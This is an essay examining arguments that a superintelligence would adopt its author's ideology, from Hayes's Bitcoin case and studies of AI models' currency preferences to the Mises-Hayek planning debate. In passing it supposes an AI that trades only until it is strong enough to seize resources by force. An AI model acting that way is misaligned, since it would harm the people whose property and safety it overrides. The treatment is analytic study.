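# Arguments That a Superintelligence Would Share the Author's Own Politics or Economics

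## What the argument says and what it assumes

Some writers on artificial intelligence predict that a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would come to share their own political, economic or moral views. Arthur Hayes, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, concludes in *Massa* (2023), an essay for the exchange, that Bitcoin is "the logical currency choice for any AI". The Chinese legal scholar Feng Xiang, in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism* (2018), expects AI to end the dominance of markets and thinks it could make a planned economy work at last. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described a benevolent superintelligence which concludes that it would be better for creatures who can suffer not to exist. These outcomes cannot all happen, because Hayes's machines pay one another in a currency that no government controls,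 Feng wants the state to control the market and own the leading AI systems, and Metzinger's scenario would leave no people to take part in an economy.

Each of the three is, or easily becomes, a convergence claim: the claim that agents will come to share a given view as they become more intelligent. The usual argument for such a claim has this form:

1. Greater intelligence finds more truth.
2. The favoured ideology is true, or is the view that a rational agent would hold.
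3. An agent that sees this will act on it.
4. Therefore a superintelligence will share the ideology.

The easiest step to grant is that a more intelligent agent finds more truth, but that step doesn't favour any ideology. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) illustrates this in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* with the proposition that the moon is green cheese. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe it, because intelligence includes skill at avoiding false beliefs as well as at reaching true ones. So greater intelligence leads an agent away from socialism if central planning works badly, and away from the views of socialism's critics if it works well. The argument favours one ideology only by assuming that the ideology is true, which the author's opponents deny. Attributing this claim to a superintelligence gives it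 authority but no evidence, because nobody has been able to consult one.

Even if a superintelligence would recognise what is right, the claim that it would act accordingly needs its own defence. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), discuss whether future people with superintelligent advisers would come to agree on what is good. They write that this agreement would have to be widespread, accurate and motivating to produce a very good future. They think people could well arrive at the correct moral view and not be motivated to act on it, much as someone can believe that they ought to give to charity and still not give. The same could be true of a superintelligence.

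### Two senses of intelligence

Whether a machine would act on what it finds depends partly on what "intelligence" means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the word for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching goals that the agent already has. An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it reach other goals. Bostrom uses this sense of intelligence when he argues for the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Instrumental skill can also be very narrow. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero can beat any human at chess but has no political or economic views.

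Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence from general intelligence like the human kind, which can also reflect on its goals and revise them. They argue that since people can do this, an intellect far beyond ours should be able to as well. Someone raised to count grains of sand, for example, could come to wonder why, and stop. In their view, the standard argument that AI endangers humanity relies on both meanings of intelligence. It assumes general intelligence to conclude that the machine would be beyond human control, but merely instrumental intelligence to conclude that it could have any goal. Writers who make a convergence claim can also switch between the two meanings, by pointing to machines that plan and predict very well and then assuming that a superintelligence would be wise about what is worth wanting.

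Häggström doubts this distinction. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and while it is deciding, its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake. Häggström argues that if the AI did switch because it judged ecosystems worthier, paperclips had never been its final goal.

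*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that evolved intelligence comes with values already in it, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a serious objection to treating intelligence and values as wholly separate. But it gives little support to forecasts of a libertarian or socialist machine, because values that come from an agent's history will differ where the histories differ.

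The word "rational" is also ambiguous. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except those that fall on a Tuesday, so when planning ahead he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. Parfit calls this preference irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be a flawless planner. So showing that an agent who is rational in Parfit's demanding sense would be a utilitarian does not show that a very intelligent agent would be.

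### What an ideology contains

An ideology is a set of factual beliefs, values and preferred institutions that people tend to hold together. Feng's essay includes all three. He believes that robots will cause mass unemployment and that AI can process enough information to replace market signals. He values an economy that provides to each according to their needs. He wants a strong state that owns the core AI platforms.

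To share Feng's ideology, a superintelligence would have to accept all of its parts, but it could easily accept some without the others. It could confirm both of his factual beliefs and not care who goes hungry. Or it could care a great deal and prefer private firms, heavy taxes and a generous payment to every citizen. The premise that intelligence finds truth applies most clearly to the factual beliefs.

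People dispute how much of the rest would follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that much apparent moral disagreement is disagreement about facts. For example, two people may differ over legal euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could bring them to agree. But they also argue that present moral agreement is shallower than it looks. Nearly everyone values health, whether they think a good life consists of pleasure or of getting what one wants, because health helps with both. With enough technology, each side could pursue its ideal directly, and the two ideals would lead to different lives. The most pleasant possible life might be a featureless bliss with hardly any preferences, which people who value getting what one wants could count as a loss. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, and so agreed that the sum of happiness is what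 matters, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which brains or other physical structures produce them most efficiently. It seems that more facts alone would not settle any of these disagreements.

### Four routes to the conclusion

People who say "a superintelligence would favour free markets" may have any of four things in mind.

People who argue that a superintelligence would share their politics or economics may mean that it will discover facts, for instance that prices gather scattered information better than any planner can. This is an ordinary economic claim that can be assessed with evidence whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

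They may mean that a superintelligence will discover a moral truth, such as that it is wrong to force people to hand over their property. This assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. It also assumes that whoever discovers the truth will be motivated to act on it. Wei Dai sketches how this could work in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. There may be facts about what one should prefer, just as there may be facts about how one should make decisions, and species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover all of them. This is one of six possibilities Dai describes, and he is unsure which is right. A moral truth might also be unwelcome to the humans who hoped for it. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, David Pearce (2019) finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would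 want "omnivorous killer apes" to exist in their present form.

A more modest reading is that the machine will find markets useful. Agents with different final goals often want the same means, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, and the security to own and exchange things is plausibly one of them. *Moral realism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a society that values paperclips above all else with one that values staples. Both would probably forbid theft, since each could make more of what it values without it. Hayes argues for Bitcoin mostly in this way, from the assumption that an AI wants to survive and to do the job its creators gave it. But the Future of Life Institute's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which presents work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a model in which rational agents trade only while trade gains them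 more than taking resources by force. Such a machine would respect the property of its equals but might stop once it was much stronger than its trading partners.

Finally, the slogan may mean that competition will select for machines that favour markets. Suppose there are many AI systems, and those that trade grow faster than those that don't. Eventually most systems will be traders, even though none has changed its views. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar process among humans, in which people who care about the distant future save more and may have more children, so people with their values could come to control most of the world's wealth. They add that this process favours patient people of any kind, including those with selfish ends or misguided ideologies.

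Pressure from a stronger rival can have the same effect. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that gives the paperclip maximiser an ultimatum. If the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips; if it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip within reach. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. The two AIs then agree about ecosystems for reasons unrelated to the truth about ecosystems. Häggström, James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy develop further cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020).

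These routes need different evidence, and a forecaster can switch between them without noticing. Data on economic growth might show that markets work well for humans, but not that a machine is obliged to respect human liberty or would gain anything by doing so.

### Forecasts, proposals and training plans

Feng writes that AI could allocate resources well enough for planning to succeed, and he calls for nationalising AI. This is a proposal about how humans should govern a powerful technology, not a forecast of what a machine would believe. The proposal could be wise even if the AI running the plan had no view about socialism, and the AI's approval would not guarantee that it was.

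A plan to train an AI to hold certain views is different again. Bostrom lists three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will want: its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal, it may have inherited its motives from a human brain copied into software, or it may have the instrumental reasons that almost any agent has. Only the instrumental reasons have much to do with intelligence itself. If libertarians build the first superintelligence and successfully train it to share their views, the forecast of a libertarian superintelligence will come true. Socialists could make their own forecast come true in the same way, so neither outcome would show which side was right.

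Developers can also aim for an AI that takes no side. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a standard of "maximum equal approval". Researchers would ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly represents their view, then choose the answer with the highest level of approval that every side reaches. If 90% of one side and 40% of the other approve of answer A, while 70% of each side approve of answer B, the standard favours B. The standard covers how an AI should talk to a divided public, and an AI could meet it perfectly whatever it would conclude about the issue by its own reasoning.

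### The substitution test

The four-step argument has a blank where the ideology goes, so a reader can test any instance of it by replacing the favoured ideology with a rival and changing nothing else. The instance fails if it reads equally well after the swap. For example, someone might argue that a superintelligence would have no class interest, would see through propaganda and would weigh all the evidence of history, so it would conclude that central planning serves people best. This argument fails the test because it reads equally well with "free markets" in place of "central planning".

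Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable of the Pebblesorters (2008, on Read the Sequences) does something similar with a value that no human holds. The Pebblesorters are a species that cares about building heaps with the correct number of pebbles. The correct numbers are the primes, such as seven, though the Pebblesorters have never worked this out. Most of them see no danger in artificial intelligence, because they are sure that such an intelligent mind would see at a glance which heaps are correct. A human reader, who has no stake in the heaps, notices that nothing in this reasoning connects intelligence with caring about pebbles.

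An argument that fails the test gives no reason, as it stands, to expect a superintelligence to hold this ideology rather than its rival. The ideology may still be true, and a superintelligence may even hold it. For example, the sentence "a superintelligence would see that there are infinitely many prime numbers" is true, but without support it is no more convincing than the same sentence with "finitely many". Once someone adds Euclid's proof, the swap no longer works, because the proof supports only "infinitely many".

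An argument passes when it depends on something particular to its own ideology, which other people can then examine. The BitMEX essay passes at least in part, because it appeals to Bitcoin's fixed limit of 21 million coins, and a defender of the dollar can't make the same appeal. An argument that passes can still be wrong, as this one would be if an AI had no use for a fixed limit. The result also depends on who reads the swapped version. A convinced socialist will tend to find the free-market version weaker than it is, for much the same reason that a Pebblesorter would reject a heap of eight, so someone who holds the rival view, or neither view, is a better judge.

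## The case that machines would choose Bitcoin

A network of computers, rather than a central bank, keeps Bitcoin's ledger and enforces its cap on supply. Supporters value Bitcoin as hard money, or money whose supply is difficult to increase. They contrast it with fiat money such as the dollar, which a government can create at will. The forecast that machines will prefer Bitcoin rests on an unusually explicit argument, and researchers have also tested how current AI models respond to questions about it.

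### Hayes's argument, step by step

In his BitMEX essay, Arthur Hayes imagines an AI called PoetAI that charges for each poem it writes. PoetAI learns from other people's poems, so it has to buy a large collection at the start and then pay for new ones as they appear. It also has to pay for chips and electricity for as long as it runs. Hayes asks what kind of money would suit a business like this.

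PoetAI first needs a payment system that is always open and fully automated, because it buys and sells at all hours, often in tiny amounts. Banks close at weekends, and PayPal, though always open, can block a customer. Hayes thinks an AI with no natural grasp of human laws would run a high risk of losing its account. The AI also has no army to force a payment company to serve it, so it should choose a system with public rules that nobody can change alone. Hayes concludes that only a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, meets these requirements.

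Hayes treats electricity as an AI's food because data and computing both require it. PoetAI therefore also needs savings that will buy as many kilowatt-hours next year as they do now, just as a worker needs wages that will still buy dinner.

Hayes then compares three kinds of money. Governments can create fiat money at almost no cost, and its value depends on politics. Gold is scarce on Earth, but asteroid mining could make it plentiful, and anyone sending gold digitally has to trust whoever stores the metal. Bitcoin has a fixed supply and needs no custodian. New coins appear only when computers use electricity to solve puzzles, which is why Hayes calls Bitcoin "energy money". He adds that an AI might outlast human civilisation and so shouldn't depend on a currency that human governments run. Gold does as well as Bitcoin on this last point, since robots could mine both.

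Paolo Ardoino, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Tether, has made the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human ability at all kinds of tasks, would choose only Bitcoin. This is much harder to defend, because Bitcoin would have to be the best money for every purpose, including paying a supplier who wants dollars.

### Where hard-money economics comes in

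The first two steps are a case of instrumental convergence, because an AI that has to buy its resources needs to make payments and keep its purchasing power whatever its final goal is. The first step also has some support from Visa, a company that Hayes's forecast would threaten. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes pieces of software paying each other well under a dollar at a time, and acknowledges that traditional payments start to become uneconomical at that size. One system for such payments, x402, had handled about $15 million in 110 million transactions by Visa's count, or roughly 14 cents each.

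But Bitcoin isn't the only money that could meet these needs. Hayes himself points out that dollars can also move on a blockchain as stablecoins, tokens whose issuers aim to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Agents also may not need a blockchain. Fidelity Digital Assets sees no guarantee that public blockchains will become the default, because banks and payment companies are building systems for AI agents too, and agents may end up using both.

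Hayes argues that PoetAI would choose Bitcoin over other digital payment systems because a fixed supply makes money hold its value and the cost of electricity determines what a bitcoin is worth. Both claims come from hard-money economics, and an economist could reject them while accepting everything he writes about PoetAI's needs.

The claim about electricity has the causation largely backwards, because bitcoin's price affects the energy spent on mining more than that energy affects the price. Bitcoin's rules adjust the difficulty of the puzzles so that new coins appear at a roughly steady rate however many computers compete for them. When the price rises, mining becomes more profitable, so more miners join and use more electricity. The price can also change a lot without a matching change in the cost of power. BlackRock's *Re-Underwriting Bitcoin* (2026) records a fall from $124,606 in October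 2025 to $58,642 in June 2026. If electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour throughout, a bitcoin would have bought about 1.25 million kilowatt-hours at the peak and 590,000 at the low. Bitcoin's fixed supply could not prevent this drop, because demand fell.

Hayes could reply that an AI should think in decades. BlackRock, which sells a Bitcoin fund, still regards Bitcoin as a possible hedge against the decline of ordinary currencies, and calculates that every developed-market currency has lost at least 99% of its value against gold over the past century. This is evidence that cash is a poor way to save for a hundred years, though the calculation assumes that the saver earned no interest. It is weaker evidence for Bitcoin, which has existed only since 2009. In its own analysis, BlackRock favours putting 1–2% of a conventional portfolio into Bitcoin, which is far from choosing it as one's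 currency.

The argument from longevity has a different weakness. PoetAI would depend on human institutions whatever money it held, because humans currently run the power stations and chip factories it needs.

Hayes and Ardoino both have money at stake. Hayes writes that he is looking for ways to "profit off of the coming AI mania". If enough investors believe that AIs will choose Bitcoin, its price could rise even if no AI ever buys it. Ardoino's interests are more mixed, because Tether holds Bitcoin but makes its money from a dollar stablecoin, which would have no use in an economy that used only Bitcoin. These interests are a good reason to check each step of the argument, but they don't show that any step is wrong.

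### Asking the models

In March 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a non-profit research group in Washington, published *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, a study of what language models choose when they have to act as economic agents. It covers 36 models from six developers. Each model answered 28 open-ended questions, seven for each of four uses of money: saving, paying, setting prices and settling debts. The researchers put every question to every model nine times, varying the randomness of the output, which gave 9,072 responses. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then classified each response by the money it favoured.

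Bitcoin came first with 48.3% of responses, ahead of stablecoins with 33.2% and fiat money with 8.9%. It was the top choice of 22 models, and no model's top choice was fiat money. Bitcoin's share rose to 79.1% for saving, where stablecoins took 6.7%, but stablecoins led for payments with 53.2% to Bitcoin's 36.0%. In 86 responses, the proposed unit for setting prices was one of energy or computing, such as the kilowatt-hour, which fits Hayes's idea that electricity is an AI's food. Such units were never the choice for saving.

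These figures support a version of Hayes's view about savings. They count against the word "only" in Ardoino's claim, because even Claude Opus 4.5, the model that favoured Bitcoin most, chose stablecoins in 7.1% of its responses.

The institute also reports that about 91% of the responses with a clear choice rejected fiat money. That figure depends on treating stablecoins as separate from dollars. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Love to Hold Bitcoin and Spend Stablecoins, Study Finds* notes that the results change a lot if stablecoins count as an extension of the existing financial system. Together, stablecoins and fiat money account for 42.1% of all responses, not far behind Bitcoin, and 58.3% of the responses about payments.

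The wording of the questions matters even more. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology* prints the instructions that every model received. They describe the model as an autonomous agent "operating independently in a digital economy", with "no inherent loyalty to any particular currency", and list the properties by which it should judge each kind of money. The list includes speed and volatility, which could favour almost any kind, but also "censorship resistance" and "programmability", which are standard selling points of cryptocurrencies.

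None of the prompts mentions Bitcoin, but several of the questions about saving leave few other answers. One specifies savings that minimise dependence on "any single third party, institution, or platform". Another concerns wealth that must pass to a successor agent in 10 to 20 years and "not depend on any single institution existing for that entire period". A third requires a store of value "not tied to any single country's monetary policy or banking system". Bank deposits and dollar stablecoins fail these conditions, so the answer "Bitcoin" may show only that the model processed the question correctly. Other questions are more open. One tells the agent to "store this value for 5 years with the goal of preserving purchasing power", and another describes an emergency fund that the agent may need at short notice.

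Blockworks' newsletter article *Will AIs choose bitcoin?* argues that the models' enthusiasm is unsurprising, because people have spent a decade filling the internet with explanations of how cryptocurrency provides censorship resistance. A language model prompted with that phrase is therefore likely to recommend cryptocurrency. The article also objects to the institute's use of "revealed preferences", a term for what people's actual choices show, because the models only described what they would do.

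Data on actual payments can't settle the matter either. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, Noah Hodge (2026) traced $52.7 million that had moved through x402 since May 2025. Of this, 99.6% was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, but nearly every seller on the system asks for USDC, so buyers had little choice. After removing suspicious flows, such as addresses paying themselves, Hodge estimated that only 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining commerce came from AI agents. Most of the rest looked like ordinary automated scripts.

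The institute acknowledges that the framing of the study's instructions may have influenced the results, and it plans to test other framings. It also says the results "indicate training data patterns, not prescriptive recommendations", and don't predict real-world adoption. These limits are hard to reconcile with its main conclusion, under the heading "AI Agents Will Demand Bitcoin Infrastructure", that policymakers and financial institutions should prepare for agents that favour systems like Bitcoin.

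### Do smarter models like Bitcoin more?

The most important finding for a convergence claim would be that the preference grows with intelligence. The Bitcoin Policy Institute claims that it does, reporting in its press release, *Study* (2026), that preferences "rose with model capability". On the study's main page, it gives results for four Anthropic models. Claude 3 Haiku chose Bitcoin in 41.3% of its responses, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 82.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 89.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 91.3%.

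The same page shows Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, at 76.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 18.3%. The full results, in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models*, include twelve Anthropic models, and the scores of the eight outside the series don't rise steadily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88.5%, but its successor, Sonnet 4.6, scored only 52.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23.8%, partly because it often refused to take part. On that page, the institute itself describes Gemini 3.1 Pro, the study's most capable model by an independent index, as "directly contradicting the idea that smarter models prefer Bitcoin", because it chose stablecoins in 56.7% of its responses and Bitcoin in 37.7%.

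There is still a weak trend in the institute's list, which orders models by their scores on that index. The upper 18 chose Bitcoin in 52% of their responses on average, against 45% for the lower 18. But the gap nearly disappears without Anthropic's models. The other 24 average 39% in the upper half and 38% in the lower half. The ordering is rough, since Claude Opus 4.1 appears below the much older Claude 3 Haiku, but it gives no sign that higher-scoring models in general favor Bitcoin more.

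The developer makes a larger difference. Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin in 68% of responses on average, and OpenAI's in 26%. The institute suggests that training data and methods explain this gap, which is plausible because developers shape how their models behave and what values they express in post-training, the stages after initial training. If competence alone led models to choose Bitcoin, leading models from different companies should give similar answers.

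If careful thought favours Bitcoin, models that reason at length before they answer should also choose it more often, but the study's results go the other way. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, chose Bitcoin in 32.1% of its responses, while the company's three chat models chose it in 56% to 60%. MiniMax's reasoning models chose it in 26% to 35%, and its model for dialogue and role-play in 53.2%. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning weakens the preference, but it doesn't support the idea that reasoning produces it.

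### The same models under different questions

In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026), Wenbin Wu of the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance set out to test the institute's result. Wu asked nine models to rank eight assets from 1 (best) to 8 (worst): Bitcoin, dollar cash, bank deposits, US Treasury bills (short-term loans to the government), gold, the cryptocurrency Ethereum, a stock index fund and housing. The models ranked the same list under eight frames, or descriptions of what the asset was for.

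| Frame | Bitcoin's mean rank | Bitcoin in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous economic agent | 1.20 | 100% |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.51 | 96.6% |
| Investment return | 3.02 | 77.3% |
| Portfolio diversifier | 3.10 | 65.5% |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 | 57.8% |
| Reliable money | 5.01 | 9.0% |
| Store of value | 5.38 | 24.7% |
| Reserve asset | 6.11 | 2.2% |

The models had the same knowledge of economics in every row, and changing the purpose was enough to move Bitcoin from near the bottom to the top. The result for "store of value" is especially relevant because the institute found 79.1% for Bitcoin in that use. The two studies differ in several ways, including their models and answer formats, but the institute told its models that they were autonomous agents, and in Wu's study that frame alone put Bitcoin in the top three every time.

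Wu also tested whether the models were reacting to Bitcoin's name or to its properties. Each asset came with a profile of eight yes-or-no attributes. Bitcoin's profile marked it as scarce and decentralised, while the Treasury bill's marked it as government-backed, easy to sell, long-established and interest-paying. Wu swapped these two profiles and asked the models to rank the assets as reliable money. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bitcoin's rank improved from 5.1 to 3.0 and the Treasury bill's fell from 3.1 to 6.5. Most of the models' rankings shifted in the same direction, though Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 3 27B ranked Bitcoin lower after the swap. Hiding the assets' names made little difference.

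Another test replaced the name "Bitcoin" with "Bitstone", an invented asset with Bitcoin's attributes. Most models ranked Bitstone about where they had ranked Bitcoin. GPT-4.1, for instance, ranked Bitstone at 5.6 and Bitcoin at 5.2.

This result gives the advocate some support because it counts against the simplest version of Blockworks' explanation, in which models merely repeat a famous name. But the models may still have learned from their training data which properties to favour. Wu also ran these tests only under the reliable-money frame, where scarcity and decentralisation were associated with worse rankings. Under the agent frame, the same attributes may well have improved rankings.

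Wu's last experiment changed a model's preference by altering its internal activity. It used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal workings Google has made public. With a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, Wu found a feature that responded almost exclusively to text about Bitcoin. Wu then strengthened or suppressed this feature while the model divided a budget among nine assets for 324 imaginary investors. Without interference, the average share in Bitcoin was 8.5%. Strengthening the feature raised that share by 5.2 percentage points, and suppressing the feature lowered it by 4.6. In a separate test, strengthening the feature made the model more favourable to an unnamed asset with Bitcoin's attributes.

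So a developer could make a model like Bitcoin more without teaching it anything new about money. At the strength Wu used, the model still gave usable answers to unrelated tasks, such as ranking planets by size, and only a few of its answers to 12 questions about economic philosophy changed. However, the corresponding feature in a smaller Gemma model had hardly any effect, and Wu did not show that Gemma uses this feature when nobody interferes with it.

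### Two competent agents, two currencies

A small example shows why the frame can matter so much. Suppose two AI agents are equally intelligent and agree on every relevant fact. Each has $1,000 and must keep all of it in either dollars or Bitcoin. They agree on these forecasts:

- In any month, Bitcoin is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%, so its average dollar value stays the same. (BlackRock reports a fall of about 20% in early June 2026, so a swing of this size is realistic.)
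- Over ten years, there is a 40% chance that someone freezes or seizes an agent's dollar account. This works out at about 0.4% a month.
- Over ten years, there is a 10% chance that an agent loses its Bitcoin through theft or a lost key, or about 0.1% a month.

The first agent owes a computing company $950 next month, and the company will switch it off if it doesn't pay. The agent should choose dollars, because holding them leaves only a 0.4% chance that it can't pay. If it holds Bitcoin, there is about a 50% chance that its savings shrink to $800 and it misses the bill.

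The second agent owes nothing and wants the highest average result in ten years. It should choose Bitcoin, because its average result would be $900 (90% of $1,000), compared with $600 (60% of $1,000) for dollars.

Neither agent has made a mistake, and each would choose the other's currency in the other's circumstances. Greater intelligence could still change their choices by improving their forecasts. If the second agent discovered that the real risk of seizure was only 5%, dollars would give it $950 on average and it should switch to them. The first agent's bill would still be due on the same date, however intelligent the agent became.

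Wu found something similar in a second group of eleven models, which ranked a slightly different list of assets. Claude Opus 4.7 put Bitcoin at 6.6 out of 8 as reliable money and first as an asset to hold for ten years. When Wu asked the models to choose between Bitcoin and a Treasury bill, all eleven chose the Treasury bill every time.

### The advocate's best reply

An advocate can accept all of this and reply that autonomous agents will be in the second agent's position. No country's law treats an AI as a person who can own a bank account, so any account it uses belongs to someone else, who can close it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave this reason in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's study, where it described itself as "an agent without legal personhood" and preferred money that it could hold without a bank's permission. On this view, the institute's instructions described an autonomous agent's situation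 correctly and so did not bias the test, and the figure that matters is Wu's mean rank of 1.20 under the agent frame.

This reply improves the forecast by narrowing it to agents that own property, answer to nobody and fear confiscation. Such agents may tend to save in Bitcoin, but that depends on laws and business arrangements as much as on intelligence. As Gizmodo points out, humans still control AI agents. An agent that buys supplies for a company can use the company's accounts, and its bills will usually be in the local currency. Governments could also give AI agents some legal right to hold money, which would weaken the case for avoiding banks.

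Even an agent with no such rights may gain less protection from Bitcoin than the second agent in the example. Whoever holds the secret key to a bitcoin can spend it, and an AI has to keep its key on some computer. A bank can't freeze that money, but the computer's owner may be able to copy the key or turn the machine off.

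## Forecasts that it would favour markets, anarchism or central planning

Forecasts of how a superintelligence would run an economy draw on a dispute that began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government could not plan an economy rationally. Friedrich Hayek developed the argument and socialist economists answered it. They disagreed about whether planning fails because human minds are too weak. If that is why it fails, a superintelligence could succeed.

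### Why a planner might lack the information

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) grants that citizens of a socialist state can trade consumer goods with one another, and that its officials may know exactly which goods people want most. But the state owns all the steel, machinery and factories, so nobody buys or sells them and they have no prices.

Mises gives the example of a new railway. It would make transport cheaper, but building it would use labour, iron, coal and machines. In a market economy, a planner can add up these costs in money and compare them with the savings, because the price of iron reflects what other producers would pay for it. Without prices, the planner has only tonnes and hours, with no common unit. Mises admits that prices leave out some things people care about, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil. He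 also accepts that planners could manage in an economy where nothing changed.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argues that information about resources and preferences is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. One mind that had all this information could find the best use of resources by pure logic, but official statistics lose this kind of knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

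Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without having to share it. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it or switch to another material, though hardly any of them know why. They would do the same if someone found a new use for tin.

Hayek calls it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could reach the same result as a market. But he argues that even this mind would need something like prices. It couldn't rethink the whole economy after every small change, so it would give each resource a number showing how much it matters to everything else. This is a reason to expect a superintelligent planner to use prices in its own bookkeeping, but not to expect it to allow private ownership of factories.

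### The planners' replies

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange accepted that planners need prices but argued that they could find them without markets. In his scheme, as described in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993), a planning board sets a price for every input and tells managers to choose the cheapest way of producing at those prices. The board raises the price of steel if it runs short and lowers it if it piles up. After enough rounds, supply should match demand. By 1967 Lange thought that a computer could solve the equations directly, and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

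Hayek objected that prices set by a board would adjust too slowly in a constantly changing economy. Cottrell and Cockshott, an economist and a computer scientist, agree that speed matters. They also warn that under Lange's original scheme, factories could run out of parts while the board was still searching for the right prices. They would rather calculate a consistent plan in advance, using hours of labour as the common unit that Mises said was missing.

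In their system, the cost of a product is the labour that goes directly into it plus the labour that went into its inputs:

*v<sub>i</sub>* = *λ<sub>i</sub>* + *a<sub>i1</sub>v<sub>1</sub>* + *a<sub>i2</sub>v<sub>2</sub>* + … + *a<sub>in</sub>v<sub>n</sub>*

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the total labour cost of one unit of product *i*, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the direct labour, and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the amount of product *j* that goes into it. The planner has to solve one equation for each product, all together. The Soviet economy had about 10 million products. Cottrell and Cockshott estimate that the standard method would have taken a mid-1980s supercomputer about 1.5 million years, and that repeated approximation would cut this to three years. But most products have few direct inputs (a loaf of bread needs flour but no ball bearings), so most of the *a<sub>ij</sub>* are zero. Skipping the zeros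 cuts the time to 17 minutes, or about a second on a computer a thousand times faster.

Soviet planners had nothing like this. In the foreword to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the economist Yuri Maltsev recalls a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that computers would need 30,000 years to finish a complete plan for the following year.

Mises had already objected that counting in labour ignores the scarcity of raw materials. If two products each take ten hours of labour in total, they count as equal even if one contains twice as much of a scarce material as the other. Cottrell and Cockshott think such defects make labour time an approximate measure, not a useless one, and point out that Mises forgives similar defects in money prices.

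A bigger difficulty is that the 17 minutes do not include the time needed to record what every factory needs. Cottrell and Cockshott set this task aside in their paper, though they believe a network of cheap computers could do it. The economist Don Lavoie, who defends Mises and Hayek, argues that some of the data does not exist yet, because nobody knows the best way to make something until people have tried several. Cottrell and Cockshott reply that a socialist society could reserve part of its labour for such experiments, and that inventors could apply to more than one agency, so that a single refusal wouldn't stop a good idea.

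Feng gives much less detail to support his claim that AI could replace market signals. He relies on "intensive feedback loops", which sound like a faster version of Lange's method, and doesn't explain how these loops would reveal what people want or which untried methods would work.

But much of his case for state control is about distribution and power, and it could be right even if central planning were inefficient. He fears that a few "data billionaires" will collect the wealth that robots create, and he thinks private companies should not own the most advanced AI, just as they should not own nuclear weapons.

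### The "superintelligent Stalin"

In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the anarchist writer William Gillis (2018) argues that central planners would fail even with vastly more computing power. He writes that a "superintelligent Stalin" could not perfectly satisfy the desires of billions of people, any more than it could crack certain kinds of encryption. The difficulty of some problems grows so fast with their size that even an enormous computer can't solve them. Human brains are so complex that a planner would have to rely on simplified models of people, which work well until somebody does something the models leave out. Gillis expects the same limits to help humans resist a superintelligence that tries to control them.

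The weak point of this argument is that it expects a planner to satisfy everyone "perfectly", when a planner only has to do better than markets. Markets don't satisfy everyone perfectly either, since a hungry person with no money has no influence on the price of bread. Gillis also doesn't show that predicting what people want is as hard as breaking a code. A baker can estimate tomorrow's sales without knowing anything about neurons. The argument is more convincing for new products and unusual tastes, where past behaviour is a poor guide.

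Even if Gillis is right, the argument is about what a superintelligence could do, not what it would value. Limits on its planning would not by themselves make the imaginary Stalin an anarchist. It might leave people free to choose, or it might give everyone the same grey coat and punish anyone who complains. Gillis argues separately that very capable minds cannot keep their values unaffected by what they learn, but the argument about planning doesn't depend on that claim.

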